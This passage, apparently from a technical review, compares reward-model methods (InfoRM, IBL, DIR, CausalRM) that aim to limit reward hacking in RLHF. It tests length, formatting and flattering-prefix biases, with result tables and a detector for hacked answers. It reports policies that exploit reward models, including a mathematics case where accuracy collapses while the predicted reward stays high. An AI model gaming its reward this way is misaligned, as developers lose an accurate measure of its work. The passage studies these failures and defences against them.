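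InfoRM did not eliminate reward hacking on harmlessness prompts, where its win rate against the starting model declined late in training. A standard reward model with a KL penalty was a strong competitor there. The penalty is a common safeguard that discourages the policy from changing the probabilities it assigns to each word. The table gives the results against that competitor on these prompts, in per cent of comparisons. The last column adds IBL, a new regulariser.

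| Language model | InfoRM: won / lost | InfoRM with IBL: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

InfoRM won more comparisons than it lost with all four language models when it used the regulariser, but lost more than it won with two of them when it didn't.

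#### Outliers as a sign of hacking

The regulariser relies on an observation about the learned state. When Miao and colleagues plotted the states of many answers, the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay far from those of the starting model, the version of the policy before reinforcement learning. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's states. The distance counts a deviation for more in directions where the starting model's answers vary little. If one direction has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance did not separate the hacked answers from the others.

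IBL subtracts this distance, multiplied by a weight, from the reward during reinforcement learning. The distance can also be used to detect unusual answers. If the starting model's states are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so one can calculate a p-value for each new answer. Miao and colleagues report the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. About 1% of the starting model's own answers would fall below 0.01 by chance. During training with a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

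A large distance shows that an answer differs from the starting model's answers, but an unusually good answer might differ from them too. The evidence that outliers are hacked comes from the judgments of GPT-4, whose instructions listed excessive caution, missing the user's intent, and verbose or repetitive text as signs of hacking.

The outliers also complicate the claim that the bottleneck filters out spurious features. If the state discarded length completely, padding an answer could not change the state. A hacked answer can become an outlier only if the state responds to something about it, so the detector works because the filtering is incomplete, at least for answers unlike those in the training data.

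### What the shorter answers show

Length is the main example of a spurious feature in both InfoRM papers. Miao and colleagues argue that people prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, so reward models wrongly reward length itself. A bottleneck should remove length only if length adds no information about the preference once the quality of the content is known.

Suppose people always prefer the better of two answers, and the better answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model identifies the better answer from content alone 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. When this content-based prediction is the longer answer, it is right 90% of the time, but when it is the shorter answer, it is right only 63% of the time. The ideal predictor therefore uses length, and the conditional-independence criterion gives no reason to expect the bottleneck to remove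 it. If annotators sometimes pick the longer of two equally good answers, length influences the recorded preference directly, so it would help predict that preference even if the model judged quality perfectly.

The penalty might still remove length because length is a weak clue to the preference. If a state records the content reading for a pair of answers, also recording which answer is longer takes another 0.96 bits and reduces uncertainty about the preference by 0.08 bits. The state without length therefore has a lower objective than the state with it at any β above 0.08. But the same calculation would remove a correct citation, or any other genuine sign of quality, if it were equally weak.

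The 2024 paper measured average answer length during training on about a dozen datasets, and policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model. The 2025 paper found the same with Llama2-7B on two datasets, and IBL shortened the answers further. Both analyses compare averages without matching the answers for quality or detail, so the shorter answers may contain less padding, less detail, or both. The InfoRM policies may also have changed less overall, because a penalised reward model tends to give less extreme scores.

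GPT-4 usually preferred the InfoRM policy's answers to the standard policy's, which makes a large loss of useful detail unlikely, although automatic judges often favour longer answers. Win rates also compare whole policies, so they do not isolate the effect of length. A more direct test would pad an answer without adding content and check whether its score rises.

### Penalising a named feature

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoRM's kind of compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed, because the objective doesn't refer to the biased feature. The paper's method, DIR, requires the developer to name the feature. When the feature is length, DIR alternates between two steps.

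1. A small classifier learns to predict whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Its input is the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer.
2. The reward model trains on the usual ranking loss plus a penalty. The penalty is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to each pair's true length label, minus the average it gives to the labels of all pairs in the batch.

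If the classifier is no better than chance, the penalty is zero. If it gives 90% probability to the right label in every pair and both labels are equally common, the penalty is 1.1 nats, while the actual information is 0.37 nats. The penalty is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is accurate, because a poor classifier can miss information about length, as a weak probe can.

Because DIR always subtracts the rejected answer from the preferred one, the preference is already fixed when the classifier predicts length. In effect, the penalty measures information about length beyond what the preference gives. In the example above, a state that recorded only which answer is better would still carry 0.12 bits about which is longer. A plain penalty on length information would penalize that state, but DIR would not. DIR could still penalize a score that reflects how much better an answer is,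 if the longer answers win by larger margins.

#### Tests on length and formatting

On the benchmark RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.533 with a standard reward model to 0.468 with DIR, so length still accounts for 22% of the variance in scores, down from 28%. This test does not match answers for quality either, so even an unbiased model's scores could correlate with length. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods because they measure bias with a correlation coefficient, which captures only linear relations, but their own main measure of length bias is also a correlation coefficient.

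They then trained policies against the reward models. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the DIR policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and the policy won 54.3% of comparisons with that baseline. On nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, DIR raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 66.2%, while InfoRM left it at 62.8%. About three quarters of DIR's gain came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, on which every method except InfoRM gained at least 14 points. With a second starting model, DIR's gain of 3.6 points was spread more evenly across the benchmarks, and InfoRM again scored slightly below the baseline.

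Unlike the length tests, the formatting test holds content constant. Li and colleagues added false preferences to the training data, for bold text in 0.7% of pairs and for lists in 1.4%. A standard reward model then preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the false examples reduced the bias about as much but lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Li and colleagues did not include InfoRM in this test, so it is unclear how much a general penalty would have helped.

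#### A flattering prefix

To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, they prefixed answers in part of the training data with "Yes, you are right." In that part, the preferred answer had the prefix in 30%, 50% or 70% of cases. At test time they added it to rejected answers. A reward model that ignores the prefix should have the same accuracy regardless of which answers had it in training.

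The table gives accuracy on this test in per cent. The first number in each cell is for training data in which the prefix usually marked the rejected answer (30%), and the second is for data in which it usually marked the preferred answer (70%).

| Share of training data with the prefix | Standard reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.0 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 86.6 | 93.6 / 85.1 |
| 40% | 88.9 / 82.6 | 90.3 / 87.2 | 93.9 / 88.6 |
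| 80% | 90.7 / 79.7 | 91.9 / 84.0 | 92.2 / 86.2 |

DIR has the highest accuracy in five of the six conditions. The difference within each cell better measures reliance on the prefix, and it is smallest for InfoRM in the first two rows. When 20% of the data had the prefix, accuracy changed by 4.6 points for InfoRM, 7.9 for the standard model and 8.5 for DIR. The last row is the only one where naming the feature reduces reliance on it more than the general penalty does. The table gives no standard deviations, so some of these differences may be noise.

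The test also covers only a narrow form of sycophancy. A fixed opening sentence is easy to detect and remove, whereas in ordinary use sycophancy may alter the whole argument of an answer to fit the user's mistaken belief.

### Splitting the state in two

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers cannot anticipate every feature a policy might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, does not require them to specify these features. It divides the language model's hidden state into a causal part and a non-causal part and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. A variational penalty limits the information in each part. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the hidden state from the two parts together, so information left out of one has to go into the other. Another network is trained to predict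 the preference from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

Although the two parts are called causal and non-causal, the exact objective separates predictive features from unpredictive ones, as the nuisance-extended bottleneck of Jeong and colleagues does for images. It has no information that would identify a predictive feature as spurious. For example, if length helps to predict preferences in the training data, the additional network can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term then pushes it into the causal part, where the reward can depend on it.

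CausalRM did better than InfoRM in most tests. On dialogue data from outside the training distribution, it ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.8% for InfoRM and 59.7% for a standard reward model. On prompts from the training distribution, the policy trained with CausalRM beat the one trained with InfoRM in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 16.9%.

#### Length and prefix tests

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and calculated each group's average reward. The averages varied little for CausalRM, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a normalised scale, but the other reward models gave longer answers markedly lower rewards. Using only preferred answers partly controls for quality. However, the comparison still mixes the effect of length with differences between problems, because harder problems need longer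 solutions and preference training determines only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

Their sycophancy test again uses a fixed opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", which they added to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, one could rank 80% of training pairs correctly by picking the answer with the phrase and guessing when both or neither have it. A standard reward model trained on clean data ranked only about 71% of test pairs correctly, so the phrase was a better predictor than the content. Similarly, in the anti-causal coloured digits, colour predicts the training label better than the digit does.

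At test time, preferred and rejected answers each had a 30% chance of having the prefix. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with the same kind of model trained on clean data.

| Reward model | Loss on the training distribution | Loss on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| InfoRM | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| CausalRM | 1.7 | 1.1 |

InfoRM's small loss is the strongest evidence that a general penalty can reduce reliance on a spurious feature in a reward model. The exact objective does not explain this result, because a one-bit state would score better under it by storing the prefix than by storing the content. Much of the difference must therefore come from the noise in the state or the way training proceeds. Part of the standard model's loss may also have a cause other than following the prefix at test time. If the test prefixes were independent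 too, a model that followed the prefix wherever it could, and otherwise read the content as well as before, would lose about 9 points. The standard model lost more than that, so it had probably also learned less from the content.

### When one spurious feature is suppressed

Penalizing a reward model for using one named feature can make the model, and then the policy, favor another. Suppose a reward model estimates an answer's quality from three clues: its reading of the content, the answer's length and the answer's formatting. Each clue equals the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and each noise term have a variance of 1. The best linear estimate gives each clue a weight of 1/4. If a debiasing method removes length, the best weights on the other two rise to 1/3. The reward model then relies more on the content, as intended, but the policy also gets a third more reward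 for each unit of extra formatting.

A general penalty on input information avoids this substitution, but only because the score still depends on length. For Gaussian variables and a single target, the exact bottleneck shrinks all three weights by the same factor at every β, so the same answer still has the highest score. The shrinkage restrains the policy only if something else competes with the score, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

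Li and colleagues trained DIR on data with two simultaneous biases, using a penalty on length, a penalty on the flattering prefix, or both. In this experiment, each penalty worked less well when combined with the other. When 40% of the data had the prefix, the length penalty alone reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.481 to 0.424, but with both penalties the correlation was 0.445. Accuracy on rejected answers with the prefix was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the prefix penalty alone and 84.4% with both. When 80% of the data had the prefix, combining the penalties made less difference. The correlation was 0.408 with the length penalty alone and 0.424 with both, and accuracy on the prefixed answers was 86.2% with the prefix penalty alone and 85.1% with both.

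In each case, suppressing a second feature undid some of the improvement on the first. The reward model may have shifted from relying on one feature to relying on the other, or the two penalties may have interfered with each other during training. Results on the prefix examples for the model with only a length penalty would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues' comparison omits them. The model with both penalties still did better than the standard one on both biases, and its overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 67.3% to 70.0%.

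The mathematics experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a policy can still exploit a reward model trained with a general penalty. On fixed pairs of solutions, InfoRM was only slightly less accurate than the standard reward model (66.1% compared with 67.9%), but the policies trained with them differed much more. The policy answered 66.9% of the test problems correctly before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it answered 67.8% correctly with the standard reward model, 74.0% with CausalRM and 48.0% with InfoRM, even though InfoRM's predicted reward stayed high. The results varied by only about one percentage point over three runs, but they come from a single implementation in a paper that proposes a competing method. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward models' preference for short solutions contributed to the hacking. If so, the policy exploited a bias towards short answers, whereas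 the bias in dialogue is usually towards long ones, and a remedy designed only to prevent padding would not have stopped it.
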